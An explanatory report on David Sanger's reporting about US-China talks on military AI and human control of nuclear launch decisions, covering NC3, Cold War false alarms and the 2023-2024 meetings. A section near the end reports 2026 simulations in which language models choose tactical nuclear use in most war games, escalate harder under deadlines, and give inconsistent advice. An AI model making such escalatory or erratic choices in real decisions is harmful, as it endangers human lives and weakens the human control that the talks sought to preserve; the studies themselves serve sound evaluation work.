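# David E. Sanger's Reporting on US-China Talks over Military AI and Nuclear Control

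## Who David Sanger is and what the talks were about

David E. Sanger is the White House and national security correspondent of *The New York Times*. From 2021 he followed the Biden administration's efforts to get China to talk about nuclear weapons, and later about artificial intelligence (AI) as well. The two countries discussed AI at three meetings: a summit between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping at Woodside, California, in November 2023, a session between officials in Geneva in May 2024, and another Biden-Xi meeting in Lima that November, where the two presidents affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Talks about AI continued after Biden left office, and in September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed to open a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

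### Sanger's career and books

Sanger joined the *Times* two months after graduating from Harvard in 1982 and has worked there ever since. He says in The Conference Board's *David Sanger* that he began as a business correspondent in the early days of Silicon Valley, spent six years in Japan as a correspondent and bureau chief, and then moved to Washington, where he has covered every president since Bill Clinton. He was on three teams that won Pulitzer Prizes, one for uncovering the causes of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster and the most recent for reporting on Russia's interference in the 2016 election. He also teaches national security policy at Harvard's Kennedy School and comments on world events for CNN, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *David E. Sanger*.

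Two of his four books are relevant to the talks with China. In *The Perfect Weapon* (2018), Sanger argued that cyberattacks let a state hurt a rival without setting off an all-out war, and that they were changing American foreign policy as fundamentally as nuclear weapons had in the 1950s. He summed up the argument in a May 2024 Council on Foreign Relations interview, *America’s New Cold Wars, With David Sanger*, where he admitted that he had expected Russia to launch far more cyberattacks on the United States during the war in Ukraine than it did.

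Sanger wrote *New Cold Wars*, published in April 2024, with the researcher Mary K. Brooks. *New Cold Wars* argues that Washington spent thirty years wrongly believing that Russia and China would settle into a Western-run order. Sanger told Axios' *Scoop* (2024) that when he began work on the book in 2020, he did not foresee that the United States would cut off chips to slow China's military, or that nuclear competition would return.

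The book links AI to China through chips, at least as Sanger has described it. US export controls, in force since October 2022, restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. In PBS's *David Sanger on “New Cold Wars” and the Return of Superpower Conflict* (2024), he defended them as a way to buy the United States time. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the book praises the controls more than any of Biden's other China policies, and that Xi had spent about an hour of the Woodside summit complaining about them. He also doubted that the controls had bought as much time as the White House believed. In a talk at Stanford, he listed AI, facial recognition and chipmaking among the Chinese advances that trouble Washington, according to CISAC's *The New Cold Wars*.

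Michael Kimmage's CSIS review, *From Cold War to Cold Wars*, identifies new technologies and their untested military uses as one of the book's three themes. Kimmage admired the narrative but thought some of the judgments were hasty, including Sanger's conclusion that globalization is over.

The book appeared four weeks before the Geneva meeting, too early to cover it. In the May 2024 interview, Sanger said that the two governments could now discuss keeping AI "a million miles away" from nuclear command and control.

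### The terms

Nuclear command and control is the authority and procedures through which a national leader decides on and orders the use of nuclear weapons. NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications, consists of the sensors, networks and computers that inform the decision and carry the order. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, distinguishes the two as ways and means. He lists five functions of the American system: maintaining the forces, planning for their use, monitoring the world for threats, supporting the president's decision, and carrying it out. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems.

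Suppose a satellite picks up the heat of a missile launch. Computers estimate where the missile is going, and radars on the ground search for it. Duty officers judge whether the alarm is real. If they think it is, they get the president on a secure line with military advisers, who describe the attack and the possible responses. If the president decides to fire, crews in missile silos, submarines or aircraft receive an order with codes that prove it is genuine. The satellite, radars, computers and secure line are all NC3, while nuclear command and control is the president's sole right to give the order and the steps for giving it.

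How long this takes depends on the policy. Under launch on warning, a country fires its nuclear weapons when sensors report an incoming attack, before it lands. The whole sequence must then fit within the missile's flight time, which Shanahan says leaves only minutes. A leader who is willing to wait, or who faces a slower crisis, may have days or weeks.

Having a human in the loop means that a person must make a given decision before a system can act on it. Not every weapon requires this; operators can set the Patriot missile defense system to intercept incoming missiles automatically, because a person would often be too slow. For nuclear weapons, the rule would mean that no computer could authorize a launch, however strongly its sensor data indicated an attack.

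Arms control means limits on weapons or their use that rivals agree to, whether binding or not. American officials sometimes use the phrase more narrowly. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, did so near the end of his time in office, in remarks published by CEPA, a Washington think tank. He used "arms control" for limits on how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, and "nuclear risk reduction" for all the practices that help to avoid mistakes and miscalculation. A promise to keep AI away from the launch decision is arms control in the broad sense, but risk reduction under Sullivan's definitions.

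### Why Washington looked for other subjects

In a November 2021 article that the NZ Herald reprinted, Sanger and William J. Broad, a science reporter at the *Times*, described how little groundwork the United States and China had for arms control talks. They began by noting that the United States had no nuclear hotline to Beijing. The two governments had never seriously discussed American missile defenses in the Pacific or Chinese experiments in blinding satellites. China rejected arms control talks outright. Its officials pointed out that the United States and Russia had each deployed five times as many warheads as China possessed, which Sanger and Broad acknowledged was accurate.

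For some sixty years that disparity had not much bothered the Pentagon. China kept a minimum deterrent, a force big enough to answer a nuclear attack but far smaller than the American or Russian one. Then analysts found that China was digging hundreds of new missile silos, and in July 2021 it tested a hypersonic missile that circled the globe and released a maneuverable glider. General John Hyten, then the second-ranking officer in the US military, thought these moves might mean China was interested in being able to strike first. He was inferring intent from hardware, and Sanger and Broad noted that nobody knew whether China would deploy the hypersonic weapon or arm it with a nuclear warhead.

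China is clearly building up its nuclear arsenal. In late 2023 the Pentagon expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, compared with roughly 3,800 for the United States and 4,500 for Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*. By November 2026 the Federation of American Scientists put the Chinese total at about 620, as cited in Noude (2026), *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*. The United States had 1,550 deployed warheads in 2023, so the ratio that Chinese officials used to quote has fallen from about five to about two and a half. China's argument from numbers still has force, but it is weaker than it was.

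Biden's aides did not expect to win that argument soon. Officials told Sanger and Broad that the talks would instead start with ways to avoid accidental conflict, then move on to each side's nuclear strategy and the dangers of attacks in cyberspace and outer space. Arms control might follow years later, perhaps as a treaty or as looser norms of behavior. Biden raised the idea of "strategic stability talks" with Xi at a virtual summit that month. The new technologies that worried the aides were hypersonic weapons, space arms and cyberweapons, but not yet AI.

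Sullivan spoke at the annual meeting of the Arms Control Association on 2 June 2023. The Deccan Herald reprint of the *Times* article on the speech has no byline, but a news digest, the Carnegie Endowment's *U.S. Will Try to Bring China Into Arms Control Talks* (2023), credits it to Julian E. Barnes and Sanger. They reported that the White House would seek a global accord under which AI could never authorize the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the loop. Sullivan gave few details. The AI rule was on a list of modest measures for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, along with crisis communication channels and advance notice of missile tests. Russia already had notification agreements with the United States and China, but those two had none with each other. Barnes and Sanger also mentioned the worry that AI could shorten decision times, which the *Times* had covered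 at length a month before.

An AI rule was an attractive subject because it would not require China to give up warheads or anyone to count them, so the argument about unequal arsenals did not apply. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the related suggestion that agreements may be easier to reach where AI and nuclear weapons meet than in other areas of either field.

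Barnes and Sanger correctly predicted that the wider effort was unlikely to succeed soon. Sullivan had offered to talk without preconditions, but Liu Pengyu, the spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told Semafor that the time was "not ready yet" for China to join nuclear arms control negotiations, because its forces were far smaller than the American and Russian ones. The two governments held a rare meeting on arms control and nonproliferation in November 2023. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reported that in May 2024 US officials were complaining that China had given no substantive answer to three proposals for reducing risk and would not schedule another meeting. That same month, however, China sent a delegation to Geneva to talk about AI.

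Nuclear diplomacy has since become harder. In a November 2025 white paper, China restated its nuclear policy without acknowledging its build-up and blamed the United States for threatening strategic stability, according to the Arms Control Association. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Sanger had warned of this in his May 2024 interview, saying there had been no progress toward a replacement.

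### How such reporting is made

Much of what the public learns about talks like these comes from officials who will not let reporters name them. The White House often briefs the press on that condition before a speech or a summit. On the day of Sullivan's speech, AFP's *US puts China at center of future arms control efforts* (2023) previewed its contents, citing "senior officials". Sanger and Broad relied on the same kind of source for the administration's step-by-step plan. After a meeting, each government publishes a readout, its own summary of what happened. Writers can rely on these readouts as evidence. Shanahan, for example, cites the White House readout of 16 November 2024 when he discusses what Biden and Xi agreed in Lima.

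Unnamed officials can reveal things that a readout would not. Sanger and Broad learned from people involved in the policy that American officials felt more urgency about China's weapons than they admitted in public. But readers cannot tell who was speaking or what that person wanted from the story, and they cannot check whether Chinese officials had heard the same message. The sourcing is also one-sided. Sanger and Broad quoted four people by name in 2021, all current or former American officials, and Barnes and Sanger quoted only Sullivan. Both articles paraphrase China's position.

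Sanger has excellent access to officials, but they don't tell him everything. In October 2022, Biden told donors at a private fundraiser in New York that the world faced its most serious nuclear danger since the Cuban missile crisis. Sanger was talking to the president's aides every week, and none of them had told him that they thought Russia might use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. When he called to ask, one aide replied that Biden had been saying the same thing in the Oval Office that morning. Sanger's account, in the transcript of Audible's *In the Room with Peter Bergen*, is a good reason not to read much into official silence on nuclear matters.

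*New Cold Wars* draws on the same access. According to the Wilson Center's *Navigating Geopolitical Tensions*, Sanger and Brooks interviewed dozens of Washington policymakers for the book, including much of Biden's national security cabinet, and traveled from Finland to Taiwan. Sanger says that the *Times* pays his way when he travels or dines with a source and that he gives no money to political campaigns. Those rules protect him from favors but don't address the shortage of Chinese officials willing to talk.

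A briefing before a meeting is therefore much better evidence of what Washington wanted than of what it got. A readout shows what one government was willing to endorse publicly. If the American and Chinese readouts contain the same commitment, both leaders probably accepted it. If only one readout contains it, the other side may have refused it, or agreed but preferred not to publicize it.

### The three meetings

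- **15 November 2023, Woodside, California:** Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI.
- **14 May 2024, Geneva:** American and Chinese officials held their first government meeting on the risks of AI.
- **16 November 2024, Lima:** Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

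## The fear that AI would shorten the time for nuclear decisions

In May 2023, a month before Sullivan's speech, the *Times* published *The Next Fear on A.I.*, an article about what the technology might do to war. In its opening paragraphs, which The Japan Times reprinted, the *Times* reported that some officials thought of the chip export controls as arms control, because they would buy time to write rules for AI in sensors, missiles and cyberweapons. The article's argument about nuclear weapons has four steps:

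1. AI speeds up battle.
2. If an attack arrives faster than people can decide what to do, the defender will want an automatic response.
3. Warnings of an attack can be false.
4. A government may therefore act on a false alarm before anyone has had time to check it.

Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who had chaired a Pentagon advisory board, thought nobody had worked out how to defend against attacks that are faster than human decisions, since the defense would have to be automatic and the signal that set it off might be false. Danny Hillis, a computer scientist who served on the same board, had fought for a policy that people must be able to turn autonomous weapons off. Pentagon officials resisted, arguing that an enemy might then be able to turn them off too. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, opposed a pause in AI development because America's adversaries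 would not pause. Both objections rest on the view that losing to a rival is more dangerous than losing control, and a government that reasons this way could well end up with the automatic defenses that worried Schmidt.

The argument moves rather quickly from battlefields to nuclear weapons. AI could change how soon a crisis leads to a missile launch and how a government uses the minutes before the missile arrives, but it cannot make the missile fly faster. Hart and Goldwater (1980), two senators who investigated the American warning system, reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that a Soviet missile fired from land would take about 30 minutes to arrive. One fired from a submarine could have taken less.

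Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, expects AI-enabled warfare to leave less time for human judgment. He fears that commanders under pressure will choose from options drawn up by an algorithm and trust the machine over their own judgment, which researchers call automation bias. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race between countries would speed up the automation of warfare and might lead some of them to delegate launch decisions to AI.

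Some evidence suggests that AI speeds up conventional war. Duncan's *Killer robots are on the horizon* reports that the US military has boasted that AI tools dramatically increased the pace of its strikes in Iran. But this is the military's own claim, and it does not show that anyone had less time for a nuclear decision.

### The false alarm of 9 November 1979

The *Times* illustrated the danger of false warnings with a Cold War alert that began when a training tape got into the wrong system. The alert happened on 9 November 1979 at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command in Colorado's Cheyenne Mountain that watches for missile attacks. The tape is probably a myth. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says that a software test simulating a Soviet attack somehow reached the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could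 not be replicated. The congressional auditor, GAO, also blamed stray test data. Retellings such as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* still include the tape.

The best source for the timing is a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter. Odom forwarded it to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The display at NORAD showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The computers automatically sent the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's operators could not tell at once that the warning was false, so they began the procedures for a mass attack.

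Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, noticed something wrong within a minute. They received data directly from the sensors as well as from NORAD. The warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars detected no missiles. The Pentagon's command center convened a threat assessment conference, an emergency call one level below the one that includes the president. The officers had ruled out an attack less than six minutes after the first alert.

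The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the delay at eight minutes. Brown had a strong incentive to make the system look good, but he was writing within two weeks of the event, and the two figures may measure different endpoints. By either count, the alarm lasted long enough for ten fighters to take off, along with the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war. The president was not aboard. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went to a higher state of alert. The Arms Control Association later stated that bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown's memo is the better evidence.

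The date of one well-known story about these alarms is uncertain. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote that Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979, and Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits that date. The Arms Control Association dates it to 3 June 1980, when a faulty chip caused another false alarm. June seems more likely, because Hart and Goldwater timed the start of that alarm at 2:26 a.m., and the chip was replacing zeros with twos in the missile count, which would explain a figure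 like 2,200.

### What an automatic response would have done

Suppose a computer had been authorized to retaliate in November 1979. If it had relied on NORAD's display, which showed a mass attack, it could have fired before the officers finished their first minute of checking. A computer that compared the display with the satellites and radars would have found the same contradiction the officers did, probably sooner.

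The Stanford researcher Lin (2025) is more pessimistic. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, published in the *Texas National Security Review*, he argues that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the 1979 signal for a real attack. He reasons that a realistic training tape supplies all the sensor data that a real attack would, so only someone who could look beyond the sensors would realize that it was false. In fact, the simulation reached the display but not the sensors, and the sensor data showed that it was false. Lin's point does apply to a more thorough simulation, or to an enemy who faked every feed at once, though even then a person might ask why Moscow would attack on a quiet day.

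A sensor error also caused a false alarm on 3 October 1979, when a radar in Oregon picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a missile launched from a submarine. The Pentagon phoned Odom at four in the morning. He told Brzezinski that the experience had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Officers needed longer than that to dismiss the November alarm a month later. The shortage of time that the *Times* worried about already existed in 1979, without AI.

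Hart and Goldwater report that from January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. Four incidents led to a threat assessment conference: the two alarms of autumn 1979, the one on 3 June 1980, and a Soviet training exercise that fired real missiles. None led to the final stage, a missile attack conference with the president. Each stage gave people a chance to stop, and an automatic response set off by the first stage would have skipped the rest.

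Officials disagreed about how reassuring this was. Brown told Carter that the system's design "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". In testimony to Congress in 1985, GAO said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". According to the National Security Archive, Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officers might have been jumpier if the same errors had come during serious tension with Moscow. After June 1980, the military made its rules more cautious. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had been required to alert the bomber force at any sign of attack. Under the new rules, in most circumstances he first had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors.

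### Patriot and Poseidon

The *Times* mentioned two weapons as examples of autonomy, one of which was the Patriot. Its automatic mode is good evidence that militaries will automate a defense when they have only seconds to react, and that they will accept the risk of mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries mistook a British and an American aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

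But Patriot is a poor model for nuclear retaliation. An interceptor is useless if it launches late, whereas retaliation doesn't stop missiles already in the air, so a country whose weapons can survive an attack can wait. The time pressure comes from launch on warning, which means firing vulnerable missiles before an attack destroys them. Lin observes that a country could reduce the danger of false alarms by getting rid of its silo-based missiles, since it would then have no need to fire them on warning. On that view, how long a president has to decide depends more on the kind of arsenal than on AI.

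Poseidon is a Russian nuclear torpedo that was in production but not yet in service at the time of the article. Russia says it can cross an ocean on its own and deliver its warhead days after launch. It illustrates autonomy but not speed, because the target country would have days to respond instead of minutes. The danger is closer to the one Hillis had in mind. Two governments might settle their crisis while the torpedo was still traveling, and it is not clear that Russia could call it back.

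A Soviet system called Perimeter is a better example than either. According to the National Security Archive, Moscow developed it in the 1980s because it feared that an American strike would kill the leadership before it could retaliate. If the system detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leaders, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit the firing order to the missile force. Perimeter was only semi-automatic, and because it required nuclear explosions, a false warning like the one in November 1979 would not by itself have met its conditions.

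### Who might take the risk

The *Times* expected the major powers to be careful because they know how an adversary would respond. Little in later writing contradicts this. Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) finds that very few scholars advocate automating nuclear use. Perimeter is a reason for some doubt, since a superpower built it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. States also have a bargaining motive to automate. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz in which automation seemed to make nuclear threats more credible because it reduced human control.

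The article also suggested that the bigger risks might come from smaller actors, such as terrorists, ransomware groups, or countries like North Korea with advanced cyber skills. This worry is separate from the one about speed. A criminal group has no missiles to launch on warning, but it might be able to corrupt the data another country's warning system relies on. In 1979 the officers were safe because the false data had reached only one part of the system, but a capable hacker would try to corrupt the other parts too.

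### The case for using AI

The most direct reply to the *Times* article is that AI could give leaders more time. *Out of the Loop Again* sets out the optimists' case that AI would make early warning more accurate because it can process huge amounts of data quickly. It might raise fewer false alarms and miss fewer real attacks. False alarms are an old problem. Hart and Goldwater explained that the satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also picked up natural sources of heat that looked like missiles. A program that could tell these from real missiles in seconds would leave the president more of the flight time to decide.

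Nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to use simulations to train a program to recognize one. The November 1979 alarm itself came from a simulation. The program could become very good at recognizing rocket debris and still miss a real attack, the rarest and most important signal.

Lin sees better uses for AI elsewhere. It could predict when missile parts will fail, so that crews can replace them beforehand. Planners could use it before a conflict to find the best route for a cruise missile. It could also help control access to the weapons by flagging personnel whose conduct needs a closer look, or by recognizing authorized people by how they walk. He considers an application less risky if mistakes do little harm, people have time to review the output, and there is a clear way to tell whether it was right. Maintenance does well on these criteria,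 but judging in a few minutes whether an attack is real does badly on all three, even though faster analysis would be most valuable there.

### Language models in simulated crises

Two studies from 2026 tested how language models make decisions about nuclear weapons. In one, Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose a move from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. Payne scored the moves on a scale where 450 meant using tactical nuclear weapons, 850 meant threatening a strategic strike and 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war.

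Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline. GPT-5.2's median peak rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, and it went from losing every game to winning three-quarters of them. Claude's median stayed at around 850 with or without a deadline. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games.

Payne's simulation also included accidents, in which it occasionally replaced a model's move with a more violent one. Only the side that had made the move was told it was unintended. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice by accident. In one of those accidents, GPT-5.2 had chosen a nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited", and the simulation turned it into a full exchange. The accidents are a fair imitation of the misleading signals in the *Times* article, because the opponent could see the move but not whether it was intended.

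The deadlines are a weaker imitation of shortened decision time because they limited the number of turns, not the time for thinking within a turn. They tested how models behave when they are about to lose rather than when they lack time to check a warning. Payne acknowledges that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, which makes its effect hard to isolate. There were also only 21 games, and the countries were fictional.

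Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a much larger sample and found less escalation. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers. Threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model. Three of the models became 4 to 8 percentage points more likely to choose a nuclear threat or nuclear use when the researchers added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option.

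The models' inconsistency is more worrying. All five answers matched on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer with six minutes might ask once and never learn that a second try would have produced different advice. But the models had to pick from a fixed list, and Jensen and colleagues point out that it did not include asking for more information, which is what the officers did in 1979. The researchers also had no human answers for comparison. The benchmark gives reason to distrust a model's advice when time is short, but it cannot show whether AI would shorten the time for a decision.

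Kimball's worry about automation bias concerns people, but neither study tested them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public and found the military group less prone to automation bias. It attributes the difference to training in decision-making and AI. This is more encouraging about duty officers than about presidents, who make the final decision and may have had neither kind of training.

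## Whether the Woodside and Geneva talks were arms control

In May 2023, the *Times* described American chip export controls on China as arms control for AI, and a year later it described the Geneva dialogue the same way. Neither is an obvious case of limits agreed between rivals, because the United States imposed the chip controls without asking China, and the officials who met in Geneva agreed on no limits.

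### The "second agenda" behind the chip controls

The *Times* also published Sanger's May 2023 article in Spanish as *El nuevo temor relacionado con la IA* (2023). Biden had presented the chip controls partly as a way to make American industry competitive again. But Sanger wrote in the opening, which The Japan Times reprinted, that the Pentagon and the National Security Council had "a second agenda: arms control". The theory was that without the chips, China's military would be slower to develop AI-driven weapons. Experts in the article thought it was too late to stop software like ChatGPT from spreading, which made chips the easier target.

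There was probably some delay, at least for China's commercial labs. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that the heads of China's top labs had been complaining about their shortage of computing power, and that some doubted they would ever catch up with their American competitors. In the same May 2026 article, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that Chinese labs are also short of money, so chips may not be the whole explanation.

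Neither of them was talking about weapons. The chip controls hinder China most in training the largest models, which takes huge numbers of advanced chips. A program that steers a drone or sorts radar signals may need far fewer, in which case China could fall well behind in chatbots but only a little behind in weapons.

The controls are better described as denial, in which one country refuses to sell its rival the parts for something it does not want the rival to have. Even if they slow Chinese weapons development, they are not arms control as the term is normally used, because China did not agree to them and they do not restrict what the United States builds.

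Denial can still lead to arms control if the country imposing it offers to stop in exchange for something. In one such trade, which people who follow the AI talks call "chips for safety", the United States would ease its controls and China would promise stronger AI safety measures. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argues that Washington should reject this trade now, as it did in 2024. He may well be right, since chips are hard to take back once delivered and promises about software are hard to check. But the refusal left a gap in the "second agenda", because the controls were supposed to allow time for rules, and Washington had ruled out the concession China most wanted in return for accepting any.

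### What Woodside was supposed to produce

Sanger noticed the difficulty before the first summit. In *Biden's Goal in Meeting With Xi*, the *Times* preview of Woodside, Sanger and Rogers (2023) wrote that the two presidents would probably announce a forum on keeping AI "away from nuclear command and control". They added that the United States was then denying China the chips it needed to develop and train AI.

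The two policies do not contradict each other, because a government can try to keep a technology from a rival and still want both countries to avoid its most dangerous use. But Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The chip controls gave them good reason for this suspicion, because the United States was already limiting Chinese AI and had said openly that it wanted to stay ahead.

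After the summit, Biden announced that the two governments would bring their experts together "to discuss risk and safety issues associated with artificial intelligence". Neither he nor the White House readout mentioned nuclear weapons in connection with AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023). Sanger and Rogers were right that there would be talks, but wrong, or at least premature, about what the talks would cover.

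Their mistake was reasonable. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Breaking Defense before the summit that the White House wanted to engage China on limiting AI in nuclear command and control. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, considered this the easiest thing to agree on, since "even the craziest dictator" would not want AI in control of nuclear weapons. The preview therefore seems accurate about what Washington wanted. Sanger and Rogers credited their prediction about fentanyl to a senior administration official, but gave no source for their AI prediction, that a nuclear forum was likely.

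They were also more careful than some of their competitors. The South China Morning Post, citing unidentified sources, reported that Biden and Xi were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. Experts doubted it, because neither country had shown any willingness to accept a binding restriction. Such a ban might not have meant much anyway, because China tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and cannot be shut off once it is running, which excludes nearly everything a military would want to build.

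A nuclear pledge was also harder to agree on than Wang supposed. In February 2023 the United States published a declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The first version included a promise to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. Two days before Woodside, Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department official in charge of arms control, explained that the United States had removed the promise so that it would not become a "stumbling block". Forty-five other countries had endorsed the declaration by then, but China had not. If the promise was an obstacle for governments that were otherwise prepared to sign an American text, it is not surprising that Biden and Xi settled for "risk and safety", which committed neither of them to discussing nuclear weapons.

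### What the Times expected of Geneva

About a week before the Geneva dialogue, the *Times* reported that American and Chinese diplomats would soon begin "what amounts to the first, tentative arms control talks" on the use of AI. They would look for common ground on how to use the technology and where to ban it, such as in nuclear command and control. The *Times* described China's agreement to take part as surprising, given its refusal to discuss the size of its arsenal.

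Sanger may have written the article, but neither of two reprints names an author. One is Bangkok Post's *US-China to discuss arms control and artificial intelligence*. The other, Times of Ahmedabad's *A New Diplomatic Strategy Emerges as Artificial Intelligence Grows* (2024), is a blog post that contains only part of the text but appears to keep the original headline. That headline describes the article better, because after three paragraphs on Geneva the article turns to a new State Department strategy for cyberspace, covering undersea cables, cloud computing and Chinese hacking of American utilities. The Bangkok Post's headline presents a passing description as the main news and omits the qualifiers "tentative" and "what amounts to".

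The *Times* had interviewed Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace, and expected him to play a key role in the talks with China. But the delegation leaders the White House announced were Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The stated purpose was only to "exchange views" on how the two governments understood the risks of advanced AI and what they were doing about them.

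American officials also told reporters to expect no joint statement and no "deliverables", the diplomatic term for concrete results, according to Capelouto (2024), in *US and China's AI talks likely won't result in any deals*. The role of AI in nuclear arsenals was probably not on the agenda. Officials stressed that American policies were not up for negotiation, according to TechCentral's *US, China to discuss AI risks amid nuclear war fears* (2024).

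These warnings are weaker evidence than they seem, because officials nearly always play down a meeting beforehand to avoid public disappointment. They had done so before Woodside in "briefing after briefing", as Sanger and Rogers put it. Still, saying that nobody plans to discuss a ban goes further than saying that talks will probably fail to produce one.

The Biden administration did ask China for a nuclear commitment in May 2024, but through a different official and outside the Geneva talks. Paul Dean, of the State Department's arms control bureau, publicly invited China and Russia to match an American statement that humans would keep control of nuclear weapons. He called such a declaration "an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour", according to Asia Financial's *US asks China to declare AI will never control its nuclear arms*. His request was closer to arms control than anything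 else the United States was doing about China and AI that month.

### Who came to Geneva

The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls. According to the White House summary, the Chinese delegation included the foreign ministry, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, the science ministry, the industry ministry, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator. Neither list includes a defense ministry. The delegations could discuss the dangers of military AI, but the people who would have to carry out a limit on it were absent.

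Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the meeting with Chhabra and Center, according to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter that translated China's readout. He managed relations with the United States, not AI. Several writers consider this the main reason the meeting went badly. Singer says the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also calls the meeting a mismatch.

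That account looks too simple, because four of the six Chinese bodies on the White House's list deal with technology or the economy. The delegations differed in who led them. A later article, Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, says China's technical agencies played a supporting role and suggests that China saw the dialogue largely as a way to steady relations with Washington, as it had used climate talks. On that view, China's aim was to hold the meeting, so it could be satisfied even if the meeting produced nothing.

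### What they talked about

The two governments published separate summaries, each containing a complaint about the other. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", but did not specify the misuse. The Chinese said they had taken "a stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure" in AI, according to the Associated Press' *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*. China also called the exchange in-depth, professional and constructive, according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The American summary does not mention nuclear weapons, and the Associated Press, which compared the two, reported no mention of them in the Chinese one.

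Later that month, an article in The Japan Times gave a friendlier account. It reported that the talks lasted seven hours at a Geneva hotel, with about nine officials on each side, and that both delegations stressed that they wanted to prevent nightmares such as a nuclear war started by a computer. The article called the participants top officials, but RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) described them as "mid-level", which seems more accurate.

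Nuclear war therefore probably did come up, even if it was not on the agenda. That partly supports the *Times*, but the delegations had only named a danger they both wanted to avoid. As far as these accounts show, they had not discussed which decisions to reserve for humans, which systems such a rule would cover, or how either country could check on the other. A week after the meeting, RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, was still recommending human control of nuclear weapons as a subject for future talks.

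Four people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times a much bleaker account two years later. They said the Americans had arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese dismissed their worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to the export controls. Their account does not necessarily conflict with the friendlier one. A Chinese official could take the risk of a computer-triggered nuclear war seriously and still find it far-fetched that a commercial AI model would escape human control. The American experts had come to discuss something closer to the second risk.

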